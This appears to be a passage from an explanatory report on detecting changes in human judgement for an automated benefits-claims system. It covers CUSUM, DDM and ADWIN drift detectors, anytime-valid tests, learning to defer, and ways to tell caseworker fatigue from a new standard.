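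Reviewer A scored recordings from every batch. Reviewer B joined in late May and scored about half of each batch from then on, giving scores that averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's on the same batches. The raw average over all reviewers therefore changed by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, even though the adjusted scores rose by 0.102 a month. From early May to 10 August, the adjusted scores rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but B's stricter scoring lowered the raw average by 0.34.

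How much the reviewers differed depended on what they were judging. B scored the agent's reply speed 1.40 standard deviations lower than A did, but they mostly agreed on whether the video had frozen. B also flagged fewer critical failures, even though B was stricter overall. Reviewers seem to differ most on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. In the benefits office, caseworkers would probably differ more over what counts as a reasonable excuse than over whether a file contains payslips. If only two of them re-judged the 400 old claims, their personal strictness could look like a change in the office's standard, so the office should divide the files among as many caseworkers as it can.

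Suppose reviewer A's average rises from 6 to 7 out of 10 over the summer and B's rises from 5 to 6, so B stays one point stricter. The scores would be the same whether the agent improved by one point or both reviewers became one point more lenient. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations. They assume that the reviewers kept interpreting the criteria in the same way, which they consider plausible because the criteria and the reviewers stayed the same. However, many of the customers in the marketplace where ratings inflated also stayed the same and rated by the same criteria.

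Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which is some independent evidence that the agent did improve. But the mix of applicants changed over the same period, and applicants from some sources may be more likely to complain than others, so the tickets can't show how much of the rise in scores was real.

A and B could settle the question by each scoring a sample of their own June recordings again in August, without seeing their earlier scores. The agent's performance in those recordings would be unchanged. If both reviewers now gave it a point more, their greater leniency would explain the whole rise. If they gave the same scores as in June, the agent must have improved since then or had easier interviews.

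### Remembered claims and missing ones

Re-judging, like measuring the noise floor, gives misleading results if caseworkers remember claims and repeat their earlier decisions. Suppose they do this for a third of the 400 claims in the first example. The 34 and 10 reversals become about 23 and 7, and the measured fall in the approval rate shrinks from 6 points to 4. To prevent this, the office can give each file to someone who didn't decide it the first time, and mix old files with new ones so caseworkers don't know which are which.

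A claim from 2024 may now contain an appeal ruling or a letter announcing the decision, so the office also has to remove anything that arrived after the original judgement. Caseworkers may also recognise an old file by its dates and apply the rules of that time, so the office should tell them to judge every claim by today's standard.

Re-judging a random sample of archived claims shows how changes in judgement affect the archive's mix of claims, which may differ from today's. Suppose caseworkers now approve 30% of complex claims instead of 50%, but judge other claims as before. If 20% of the archived claims are complex, re-judging will show the overall approval rate falling by 4 percentage points. If half of today's claims are complex, the same change lowers today's approval rate by 10 points. The office can correct for this by calculating the change separately for each type of claim and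 weighting the results by today's mix.

Weighting can't make up for a kind of claim that is missing from the archive. If people who work through delivery apps first applied in 2025, the 2024 claims can't show how caseworkers judge them. Having only a few such claims is nearly as bad, since a random sample of 400 files would include about four of a type that made up 1% of the archive. Selecting extra cases of a rare type helps only if the archive has them. McClellan and colleagues describe the same problem in exams. If few students earned the top score the first time but many do the second time, there are hardly any earlier top-scoring answers to use in checking the raters.

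Automation makes this worse over time. Once the system decides most claims, the files it adds to the archive contain its own decisions, and comparing those with a caseworker's judgement doesn't show whether caseworkers have changed. The office's last broad collection of human decisions also resembles current claims less each year. To have human decisions to re-judge in 2028, the office needs caseworkers to decide a random sample of claims in 2026, including new kinds, and a second caseworker to judge some of them independently.

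## How is a change detected in a stream of new decisions?

Re-judging archived claims takes a special effort each time. To notice a change within weeks, the benefits office can have caseworkers judge some new claims as they arrive. Suppose it picks 2% of them at random, regardless of the system's confidence, and a caseworker decides each one without seeing the system's decision. These claims are the *audit sample*, and the share on which the caseworker and the system disagree is the *disagreement rate*.

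The rate at which caseworkers disagree with the system is above zero even when the standard hasn't changed, because caseworkers are inconsistent and the system makes mistakes. Suppose this rate has long been 10%. The office wants an alarm soon after the rate rises, but not whenever a few disagreements happen to fall close together. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* formalises this trade-off by defining the best rule as the one with the shortest expected *detection delay* (the time from the change to the alarm) among all rules that run for at least a chosen average time before a false alarm.

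### A running total of the evidence

The classic method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published it in 1954 as a tool for quality control, according to the Swiss university EPFL. The office first chooses the increase it wants to catch, say from 10% to 20%. It then scores each label by the logarithm of how much more likely that label is at the new rate than at the old one. A disagreement scores ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.693 and an agreement scores ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118. The office adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h:

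S_new = max(0, S_old + score), with an alarm if S_new ≥ h

Starting from zero, the sequence agree, disagree, agree, agree, disagree gives totals of 0, 0.69, 0.58, 0.46 and 1.15. When the disagreement rate is 10%, the average score is 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.118 = −0.037, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At 20%, the average score is +0.044 and the total climbs. Without the reset to zero, a year with few disagreements would leave a large negative total, which later disagreements would have to cancel before they could trigger an alarm.

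### How long detection takes

The average score after the change, 0.0444, measures the information in each label, in units called nats. A threshold of ln 10,000 = 9.21 is high enough to limit false alarms to about one per 10,000 labels. The expected delay is roughly the threshold divided by the information per label:

delay ≈ 9.21 / 0.0444 ≈ 207 labels

Since caseworkers check only 2% of claims, the system makes about 10,400 decisions before the alarm. Ten more in every 100 are now wrong by the caseworkers' standard, which adds about 1,040 wrong decisions.

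This is a first-order approximation of the kind associated with Lorden's *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971), which proposed simple rules that are optimal in the limit as false alarms become very rare. It is cautious for the office. A closer approximation suggests that a threshold of 9.21 would give only one false alarm in several hundred thousand labels. A threshold of about 5.7 would give one in 10,000 and shorten the delay to about 110 labels. Individual delays also vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 100 labels at the higher threshold.

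The delay depends heavily on the size of the change. The figures below use the first-order formula with a threshold of 9.21 and assume that the office has set its scores for the increase that actually happens.

| Disagreement rises from 10% to | Information per label | Delay in labels | Decisions meanwhile | Extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.0021 | 4,380 | 219,000 | 4,380 |
| 15% | 0.0122 | 753 | 37,600 | 1,880 |
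| 20% | 0.0444 | 207 | 10,400 | 1,040 |
| 30% | 0.1537 | 60 | 3,000 | 600 |

A small change therefore causes more wrong decisions before the alarm than a large one. Checking more than 2% of claims would reduce these wrong decisions, and a later section covers the cost.

The delay can be much longer if the office has set its scores for a different increase from the one that occurs. If the scores are set for a rise to 20%, the total tends to fall as long as the true rate is below 14.5%, so a rise to 12% might go unnoticed for more than 10,000 labels.

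The 10% baseline is uncertain too. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du, 2013) surveys the classic results, which assume that the distributions before and after the change are both known. If the office estimated its baseline from 400 labels, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 13%. False alarms would then come about every 4,000 labels. *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) reverses the usual problem to deal with this uncertainty. The user fixes an acceptable delay for detecting a given new rate, then looks for the rule with the fewest false alarms across the possible old rates.

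### Detectors that estimate the baseline themselves

*Learning with Drift Detection*, by Gama, Medas and colleagues, describes the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which doesn't need a rate in advance. The program tracks the overall error rate p since it last started and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of labels so far. It stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest. If p + s later exceeds the stored p by two of the stored standard errors, the program gives a warning. At three, it declares a change and retrains the model on the labels that have arrived since the warning. If the error rate falls back after a warning, the program treats the warning as a false alarm.

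Suppose the office starts DDM, and the disagreement rate is 10% for the first 1,000 labels and 20% from then on. If p and s were lowest just before the change, the warning comes after about 105 more labels and the alarm after about 240. If the rate instead stays at 10% for 10,000 labels before rising, the alarm takes about 640 more labels, because the old results dilute the new ones in the overall average. DDM is therefore slowest where a standard has been stable for years.

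Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets with three learning algorithms. On one dataset with abrupt changes, DDM cut a decision tree's final error rate from 26.5% to 1.6%. On the only dataset whose changes they call gradual, in which a circle separating two classes moves and grows in steps, the tree's error rate fell from 20.5% to 10.9%. The neural network's error rate fell only from 23.3% to 22.5%, and the simplest algorithm did slightly worse with DDM.

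They also tried to predict electricity price movements in New South Wales. On the last day in the data, a tree trained on all earlier records was wrong 18.7% of the time, while a tree trained on the 3,836 most recent records, which DDM selected, was wrong 10.4% of the time. That matched the best result from an extensive search over starting dates. In these tests the right answer followed every prediction, whereas the benefits office gets the right answer for one in every 50 decisions.

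ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent results, cuts it at different points and compares the averages on either side. If the averages differ by more than a threshold, it reports a change and drops the older part of the window (*skmultiflow.drift detection.ADWIN*, scikit-multiflow's documentation for a free version). Bifet and Gavaldà designed ADWIN so that users wouldn't have to guess how fast change happens, and proved limits on its rates of false alarms and missed changes (*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, 2007).

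Suppose the window holds 600 labels with 10% disagreement followed by 400 with 20%. Cutting it in the middle gives averages of 10% and 18%, while cutting it after label 600 gives 10% and 20%. If that 10-point gap is large enough for an alarm, the program keeps only the last 400 labels. Because the program tries many cuts, it must require a larger gap than a test at one fixed point would. It therefore usually needs more labels to detect a change than a CUSUM chart set for the increase that actually occurs.

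*Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing* (Grulich, Saitenmacher and colleagues) identifies bottlenecks that slow ADWIN on fast data streams, but an office with a few hundred human labels a week is unlikely to notice them.

CUSUM suits an abrupt change whose size the office can roughly anticipate, and DDM suits an abrupt change that comes soon after training. ADWIN is safer if the change may be gradual, because it can drop old labels several times as the rate climbs. Gradual change slows every detector. If the rise from 10% to 20% is spread evenly over 1,000 labels, the CUSUM chart and DDM (after 1,000 labels with no change) both take about 900 labels to detect it, by which time the rate has reached 19%.

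### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A conventional test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If the office tests each week's labels separately for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%. An *anytime-valid test* keeps that chance at 5% however many times the office checks the data.

One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the disagreement rate has risen from 10% to 20%. Each disagreement doubles her money, because it is twice as likely at 20%. Each agreement multiplies her money by 0.80/0.90 = 0.889. If the rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 = 1, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality, a theorem that applies to fair games, limits her chance of ever reaching £20 to at most 1 in 20. The office can therefore check her total after every label and raise an alarm if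 it reaches £20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The logarithm of the gambler's money is the CUSUM total without the reset. If the rate is 20% from the start, she reaches £20 after about ln 20 / 0.0444 = 67 labels. But if the rate rises only after 1,000 labels, she has almost nothing left by then and needs about 890 more labels to reach £20. The office could instead start a new gambler each month and require each to reach £240. The chance that any of the twelve gamblers raises a false alarm over a year is then at most 5%, and a change at the start of a month takes about 123 labels to detect.

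A CUSUM chart will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough, which is acceptable if alarms are easy to check. An anytime-valid test is more useful when an alarm would lead to something disruptive, such as withdrawing the system.

### When people choose between two options

CUSUM can also detect changes in preferences. In the first section's example, the share of caseworkers who chose the short refusal letter over the long one fell from 69% to 40%. Each choice of the long letter scores ln(0.60/0.31) = +0.66, and each choice of the short one scores ln(0.40/0.69) = −0.55. The average score after the change is 0.178, so with a threshold of 9.21, CUSUM takes about 52 comparisons to detect the change.

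With 20 draft letters instead of two, the office probably won't know in advance which scores will change. It can still search its records for the dates when they did. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, divide a series of comparisons into periods and fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each. Their algorithm looks for the division with the lowest total of

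misfit in all periods + γ × number of periods

where misfit is the negative logarithm of the probability that the fitted models give to the observed choices. The penalty γ stops the algorithm from adding a boundary for every random fluctuation. Suppose the office has 500 choices between the two letters from before the change and 500 from after it. One model for all 1,000 has a misfit of 689, while separate models for the two halves have a combined misfit of 646. With a penalty of 10 per period, the totals are 699 and 666, so the algorithm keeps the boundary. A second step searches around each boundary again to place it more precisely.

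The method needs many more comparisons when there are more options. If people may compare any pair, the theory requires roughly four times as many comparisons between changes for 20 letters as for 10. In simulations with 10 options, three changes and 500 comparisons per period, the method found the right number of changes in all 100 runs, and the largest error in locating a change in each run averaged 9 comparisons. But the simulated changes were drastic, such as reversing the whole ranking.

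*Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates* (Han and Lee, 2024) adds known features of the options to the model. For letters, these might be length and the number of regulations cited. Part of each letter's score then comes from its features, so choices between some letters also provide evidence about others. In Han and Lee's simulations, their method found the right number of changes in 96% to 100% of runs, compared with 60% to 95% for the earlier method. Only their method used the features, but it also did better in simulations without features.

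Both research groups applied their methods to NBA basketball results from the 1980–81 season to 2015–16, treating each game as a comparison between two of 24 teams. Li and colleagues found seven changes. One came in 1998, when Michael Jordan retired from the Chicago Bulls. The Bulls had the highest score in the period before this change and the lowest in the period after. By the fitted scores, their chance of beating the San Antonio Spurs fell from 62% to 11%.

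Han and Lee found nine changes and say that one of the additional ones reflects Jordan's first retirement. The evidence for that explanation is weak. Their boundary falls after the 1994–95 season, but Jordan retired in 1993 and returned in March 1995. The Bulls' score also rose only from 0.88 to 0.95, while the Miami Heat's rose from −0.25 to 0.88. Almost any date has a memorable event near it, so an office that finds a change point in its own data should check it against the dated change log recommended earlier.

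### Labels that arrive late

Suppose the office makes 5,000 decisions a week, 100 of which go into its audit sample, and caseworkers take three weeks to judge each audited claim. The 207 labels needed for an alarm still take about two weeks to accumulate, but the first label from after the change arrives three weeks late. The system makes another 15,000 decisions during those three weeks, which raises the number of extra wrong decisions from 1,040 to about 2,540. Judging audit claims before other work would shorten the delay.

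Delays can also cause false alarms if some claims take longer than others. Suppose caseworkers disagree with the system on 5% of simple claims and 30% of complex ones. If 80% of claims are simple, the overall disagreement rate is 10%. If a backlog clears and the results of 100 complex claims arrive together, about 30 will be disagreements. The CUSUM total will rise by about 12.5, which is enough to trigger an alarm even though no caseworker has changed her standard. The office can avoid this by grouping results by the week each claim arrived and waiting until nearly all of a week's results are in.

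*Beta Distribution Drift Detection* (2018) describes a method designed for labels that come in such batches. The program models past error rates with a probability distribution and compares each new batch's error rate with it. It warns if the new rate lies above the range that contains 95% of the distribution, and reports a change if it lies above the range that contains 99.7%.

Some labels never arrive. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that correct answers in medicine are often late, costly or unavailable. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the American regulator had a plan for monitoring after release. The office should also track how many audit claims are still open, because if caseworkers tend to leave the hardest ones unfinished, the finished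 ones will understate disagreement.

### When the case mix changes too

The disagreement rate can double without any change in the standard. Suppose the rate is 5% for simple claims and 30% for complex ones. If the share of simple claims falls from 80% to 40%, the overall rate rises from 10% to 20% (0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30%). Only the mix of claims has changed, which is called covariate shift, so the system's training labels are still valid.

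The office can prevent this false alarm by scoring each label against the usual disagreement rate for that type of claim. Suppose it wants to detect a doubling of these rates, from 5% to 10% for simple claims and from 30% to 60% for complex ones. A disagreement scores ln 2 = 0.693 for either type. An agreement scores ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054 on a simple claim and ln(0.40/0.70) = −0.560 on a complex one. At the usual rates, the average score is negative for both types, so no mix of simple and complex claims will make the total climb.

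Dolin and colleagues recommend separate tests for a change in the mix of cases and a change in the standard used to judge them. However, their test for the standard compares the combined distribution of cases and labels, and is valid only if the mix has stayed the same, so a change in the mix alone could trigger it.

Scoring each type of claim separately doesn't show whether human judgements have changed if the claims within a type have changed, for instance if complex claims now involve four employers instead of two. Having people re-judge archived claims can show this, because the claims are the same ones that were judged before.

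### Many groups, many false alarms

An average can hide a large change in a small group. If disagreement doubles to 20% for self-employed claimants, who make 5% of claims, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.5%. A separate chart for this group would show the change, but the group supplies only one in 20 audit labels. Collecting 207 labels from the group would take about 207,000 decisions, unless the office checks a larger share of these claims.

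Separate charts also multiply false alarms if the groups overlap. Suppose the office divides claims in ten ways, such as by age, region and type of work, with five groups in each division. That makes 50 charts, and each label is counted in ten of them. If each chart raises one false alarm per 10,000 of its own labels, the office will get about ten false alarms for every 10,000 labels it collects. Raising the threshold by ln 10 = 2.3, to 11.5, is enough to offset this. The delay within each group rises from 207 labels to only 259, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of charts.

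An office with hundreds of charts might prefer to limit the share of its alarms that are false. Dolin and colleagues suggest two procedures, SAFFRON and e-BH. SAFFRON handles tests that arrive one after another. It gives each test a share of a limited error budget, which grows when a test detects a change. e-BH uses measures of evidence such as the gambler's money. To keep the expected share of false alarms below 10% with 50 groups, it flags a single group only if its gambler has at least £500, but it can flag five groups if each gambler has at least £100. This limit holds even when groups overlap.

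### Labelling only selected cases

Some detectors are designed to reduce labelling by choosing which cases people judge. *Time to Retrain?* presents CDSeer, which uses a second model called an inspector. CDSeer sorts the latest 1,000 cases into clusters of similar ones and selects one from each for an expert to label. The expert can substitute another case from the same cluster or skip some cases. CDSeer then copies the labels to similar cases and trains the inspector on them. The Page–Hinkley test, a variant of CUSUM, raises an alarm when the inspector and the deployed model start to disagree more often.

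The researchers, from Concordia University and the telecoms company Ericsson, compared the CDSeer detector with the Page–Hinkley test, which was given every label, and with ECHO, which requests labels when its own model has low confidence. In three datasets, they knew when the changes had happened. Each cell shows the share of alarms that were correct, followed by the share of changes detected.

| Data | Page–Hinkley, all labels | ECHO | CDSeer |
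|---|---|---|---|
| Network congestion at Ericsson | 100% / 50% | 14% / 100% (labels 48% of cases) | 71% / 100% (labels 0.6%) |
| Artificial data, SEA | 100% / 100% | 50% / 50% (labels 100%) | 62% / 80% (labels 0.6%) |
| Artificial data, Sine | 100% / 50% | 100% / 50% (labels 0.03%) | 48% / 80% (labels 0.6%) |

On the Ericsson data, CDSeer made 80 requests for labels in a month, while ECHO made 22,459. CDSeer detected at least as many changes as the fully labelled test on two of the three datasets, but 29% to 52% of its alarms were false. Ericsson's engineers accepted this because they could check an alarm quickly. Each dataset had only two changes, so the percentages are rough even after five runs.

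The benefits office would face two difficulties that these tests didn't include. The researchers answered every request for a label correctly, but caseworkers sometimes reverse themselves. CDSeer kept only the latest 15 labels in memory, so one inconsistent decision could affect many copied labels. Copying also assumes that similar cases deserve the same decision. Claims with payslips and claims with only an employer's letter might fall into the same cluster. A caseworker's refusal of one letter-only claim could then be copied to claims with payslips, or her approval of a claim with payslips could be copied to letter-only claims and hide the new rule.

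CDSeer doesn't choose cases at random, so its labels can't directly show how often caseworkers disagree with the system overall. The office could use CDSeer for early warnings and keep a random audit sample to measure the disagreement rate.

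## Which changes in human judgement should the system follow?

Suppose caseworkers used to disagree with the system on 10% of audited claims and now disagree on 20%, although the mix of claims hasn't changed. They may have adopted a new standard, in which case the office should consider retraining the system to follow them. Or they may have become tired or careless, in which case the system should rely on them less. A CUSUM chart raises the same alarm either way. If the office mistakes carelessness for a new standard, it will train the system on errors, and if it makes the opposite mistake, the system will keep applying the old standard.

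### Relying less on a tired expert

In *learning to defer*, a program learns to decide cases and also to choose which ones to pass to a human expert. Most versions assume that the expert is equally reliable at all times. Mou and colleagues, who found the drifting photograph annotators described earlier, let the expert's reliability vary with time t. Their program passes on a case if

P_t(expert is right | case) ≥ probability of the classifier's most likely answer

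Suppose the classifier gives a claim an 85% chance of deserving approval. If a caseworker is right about such claims 92% of the time in the morning but only 78% late in the afternoon, the program should ask her in the morning and decide alone in the afternoon. Tracking her reliability helps only if it moves from one side of the classifier's 85% to the other. If she were still right 88% of the time in the afternoon, the program should always ask her.

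The program has to learn these probabilities from examples. It divides a total of 1 among the possible answers and one extra option, "defer", and training minimises a penalty:

penalty = −ln(share of the right answer) − ln(share of "defer")

The second term counts only if the expert was right. With enough data, the average penalty is lowest when each answer gets a share proportional to its probability and "defer" gets a share proportional to the expert's chance of being right. In the morning, approval gets 0.85/1.92 = 44%, refusal 8% and "defer" 48%, so the program asks the caseworker. In the afternoon, the shares are 48%, 8% and 44%, so it approves the claim itself.

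Mou and colleagues built two versions and compared both with standard learning to defer, which ignores time. The first has a separate "defer" output for each step of a session. The second uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from case to case. The network also receives the result of the latest check on whether the expert was right. These checks exist only for cases that the program passed to the expert, so the network keeps the last result until the next check.

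| Task and measure | Simulated expert | Standard | Output per step | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, accuracy | Sharp late decline | 90.38% | 93.83% | 93.70% |
| | Temporary lapse | 91.51% | 93.52% | 93.66% |
| | Mild late decline | 93.93% | 94.86% | 94.84% |
| Chest X-rays, AUC | Radiologist, general work | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| | Radiologist, emergency department | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
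| Abusive tweets, accuracy | Steady decline | 90.70% | 91.62% | 92.05% |
| | Warm-up, then fatigue | 91.14% | 92.37% | 92.48% |
| | Improvement with practice | 93.03% | 93.43% | 93.90% |

All these results come from simulated experts. An expert's probability of being right at each step depended on the time but not on the difficulty of the case. For the photographs, the probabilities followed the records of three real annotators. For the tweets, the researchers invented them. For the X-rays, they took the pattern of accuracy over a working week from a study of trainee radiologists. Within the accuracy range of real radiologists, about 70% to 89%, this drift was too small to change which cases the program should pass on, so they amplified it until accuracy varied between about 50% and 100%. The X-ray results therefore show that the method can follow an expert who drifts a great deal, but not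 how much a hospital would gain from using it.

In a replay of 200 real answers from each of the three photograph annotators, the recurrent version beat the standard method by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance. These annotators were among the few whose accuracy had dropped sharply, so the gain would probably be smaller with a typical annotator.

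The checks on the expert mattered little. Without them, the recurrent version lost at most 0.36 points on the photographs, because it had already learned from the training data when each expert would become less accurate. The checks helped more when the researchers unexpectedly lowered an expert's accuracy by 15 points for five steps, but they still added only 0.20 to 0.58 points. For the annotator with the temporary lapse, the advantage over the standard method shrank from 2.15 points to 0.74. The method therefore suits fatigue that follows a familiar daily pattern better than it suits an unfamiliar change.

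### The fixed truth behind the method

To check whether an expert was right, the program needs a correct answer. Mou and colleagues assume that the probability of each answer being correct for a given case stays the same while the expert changes. This assumption is reasonable for an X-ray, since whether a bone is fractured doesn't depend on how tired the radiologist is. It fails for labels that record a judgement, because the correct answer changes when the office's standard does.

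Suppose the office checks caseworkers against answers recorded in 2024, and they match 95% of them. Then the office stops accepting employers' letters as proof of earnings. Claims supported only by a letter make up 12% of the total, and caseworkers now refuse 95% of those, while the recorded answer is still "approve". Caseworkers now match only 0.88 × 95% + 0.12 × 5% = 84% of the recorded answers. When the classifier has 90% confidence in its answer to a claim, the program used to ask a caseworker and now decides alone. It consults caseworkers less, as it would if they were tired, even though they apply the current rule as accurately as they applied the old one.

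The office could check each caseworker against what her colleagues decide today, which would bring her score back to 95%. But the classifier would still give letter-only claims a 97% chance of deserving approval. Because this is higher than her score, the program would approve these claims without sending them to a caseworker. The office would have to correct the classifier too, and to do that it would first have to decide whether to follow the caseworkers.

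The experiment with tweets has the same weakness. Whether a tweet is hate speech or merely offensive is partly a matter of judgement, but the test treats the dataset's label as the truth. It therefore can't distinguish someone who changed her view of hate speech after careful thought from someone who stopped paying attention.

A program that stops consulting an expert also can't detect when she recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending her a case to check. The random audit sample would serve this purpose.

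### Telling carelessness from a new standard

One of the most informative checks is to have two caseworkers judge the same claims independently. Suppose the system applies the old standard exactly, and each caseworker normally departs from her own standard 10% of the time. The caseworkers' rate of disagreement with the system can then double in two ways.

| Situation | A caseworker disagrees with the system | Two caseworkers disagree with each other |
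|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10% | 18% |
| Caseworkers make twice as many careless decisions | 20% | 32% |
| Caseworkers reverse their standard for one claim in eight | 20% | 18% |

Careless caseworkers disagree with each other more often, while those who share a new standard agree as much as before. If two caseworkers judged the same 100 claims, an office that used 25 disagreements as the cutoff between carelessness and a new standard would choose the right explanation more than nine times in ten. The test is less clear while a new standard is still spreading, because caseworkers who have adopted it will disagree with those who haven't.

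The time of a decision can also help distinguish fatigue from a new standard. If caseworkers refuse more claims at four in the afternoon than at nine in the morning, and return to normal the next day, fatigue is a likely cause, because a caseworker with a new standard should apply it at every hour. The study behind the X-ray simulation found such a pattern in 117,402 reports. The match between trainees' drafts and the final versions worsened as the day went on, partly recovered around midday, and recovered less towards the end of the week. The office has to spread claims over the day at random, since staff who leave difficult files until the afternoon would produce the same pattern without being tired.

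Disagreements between the system and staff are easier to interpret when they match a documented rule change. If they begin in the week a circular about payslips is issued, and nearly all involve claims without payslips, the circular probably caused them, since carelessness would affect other claims too. But the lack of a document proves little, because offices often change their practice without writing anything down.

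*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes further tests for people who rate chatbot answers. A rater may have no view, make one up on the spot, respond to the wording or order of the questions, or hold a settled preference. Researchers would repeat the questions, reword them and change their order, and trust the ratings more if they stayed the same.

If the repeats were months apart, the repeat test would penalise anyone who had changed her mind for good reason. The office should therefore measure people's consistency using repeats within a short period, as it would when measuring the noise floor.

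Consistency doesn't show that people understood the question the same way. The researchers point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply her own meaning with perfect consistency. Two caseworkers could do the same with "reasonable excuse".

Removing inconsistent people can also change the standard. When the researchers dropped the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. An office that excluded its least consistent caseworkers to improve quality could shift its approval rate without intending to.

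### When a whole team is under strain

The comparison between two caseworkers assumes that they become careless independently. If a long backlog makes the whole team impatient, they may all refuse borderline claims and still agree with one another. The office could easily mistake their agreement for a new standard.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for such effects. They define a "rater state shift" as a sustained, systematic change in someone's emotions, attention or self-control that results from working conditions and other pressures. If a fraction f of judgements come from people in the changed state, and the state changes the probability of a given judgement by δ, the average changes by

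shift = f × δ

Suppose caseworkers make 20% of their decisions under strain, and strain lowers the approval rate for those decisions by 15 percentage points. The overall approval rate then falls by 3 points whether the office collects a thousand decisions or a million, because averaging cancels errors only when some raise the rate and others lower it.

Shared conditions also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 people give one judgement each but work in teams of 200, and judgements within a team have a correlation of 0.1, the sample gives only as much information as about 48 independent judgements (1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1)). For an approval rate near 50%, the margin of error grows from about 3 points to about 14. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured this correlation for people who rate chatbot answers.

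Records rarely describe anyone's state of mind, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose using indirect signs. Timestamps show how long someone has been working and how long she pauses between judgements, and her recent cases show what share of the material was distressing. Analysts can then check whether judgements drift within sessions and whether several people shift at the same time, especially around a change of instructions or employer policy. The hypothesis would gain support if drift remained after analysts accounted for the topic, the instructions and the version of the model under evaluation, and would lose support if they found no drift or it disappeared after those adjustments.

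A simultaneous shift just after new instructions is ambiguous, because people who follow them will also shift together. The benefits office should look at claims the new instructions don't affect. If refusals of those claims also rise, then fall when the backlog clears, strain is the better explanation.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk haven't tested the framework on data. Most of the evidence they cite for strain comes from content moderation, and they acknowledge that direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers is limited. Their planned pilot would measure the emotional style of three versions of an open language model on 200 prompts. It would check whether the measurements are reliable, but it includes no records of individual raters, so it couldn't show that anyone's state had caused the style.

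### Why choices alone may not explain a change

Keswani and colleagues suggest that if the participants in the kidney study who came to rely on one feature were just tired, a system should follow their earlier choices, which took more into account. If they were settling their views, it should follow their later choices. Participants who kept using many features may not have settled their views yet, in which case the researchers would show them more cases and wait. If they instead believe that each patient deserves complex deliberation, a system could follow their current choices and point out the inconsistencies to them.

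If a tired person and one who has made up her mind have the same probability of choosing each patient at every session, researchers can't distinguish them by their choices. Collecting more choices can't help, just as more cases can't help the monitors that use only cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need data about people's reasons.

Researchers can create conditions in which the explanations predict different choices. After a good rest, the tired person should start using more features again, and the other shouldn't. The kidney study provides a little evidence of this kind. Participants had about two days on average to recover between its short sessions, yet the narrowing continued from one session to the next. That counts against simple fatigue, but not against growing boredom with the study. Rest doesn't settle every case, since someone may still rely on one feature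 out of habit afterwards.

Asking people for their reasons can reveal things that their choices don't show. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about similar kidney decisions. Four changed their opinions during the discussion, and six expressed uncertainty, with some saying that more information about the patients might change their decision. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules, such as counting a feature only above a certain level. A simple model fitted to the choices of someone with a fixed threshold could give that feature a different weight in each session, depending on which patients she saw, but her explanation would show that her rule hadn't changed.

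But people's explanations aren't always reliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and described it as the one they had selected. Participants didn't notice the swap in 91% of these 200 trials. One person had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, but then praised the "specific and accurate information" in the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

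Wu's participants were judging unfamiliar text and couldn't see the two answers side by side when they explained their choices. A caseworker might be more likely to notice a swapped decision in a case she had studied. Some participants also gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so their explanations were still somewhat informative. Wu recommends, among other remedies, that people state their criteria before they decide. The benefits office could also test a stated reason. If a caseworker says she refused a claim because it had no payslips, the office can later give her a disguised copy with payslips added. If she still refuses it, the missing payslips weren't the whole reason.

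Even when the office knows why a caseworker's judgement changed, it may still have to decide whether the system should follow the change. For example, a caseworker might become stricter after handling three fraudulent claims in a month. She may have learned to recognise fraud, or three vivid cases may have made fraud seem more common than it is. Keswani and colleagues distinguish "legitimate" changes from arbitrary ones, but someone still has to judge which reasons for a change are good.

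### Whose judgement, and from when

In an earlier example, caseworkers accepted 40% of late claims in 2024 and 60% of similar claims in 2026, under the same written rule. For every 1,000 late claims, the payments of at least 200 people depend on which year's standard the system follows. Keswani and colleagues say the system could follow the earlier judgement, the later one, some combination of the two, or neither.

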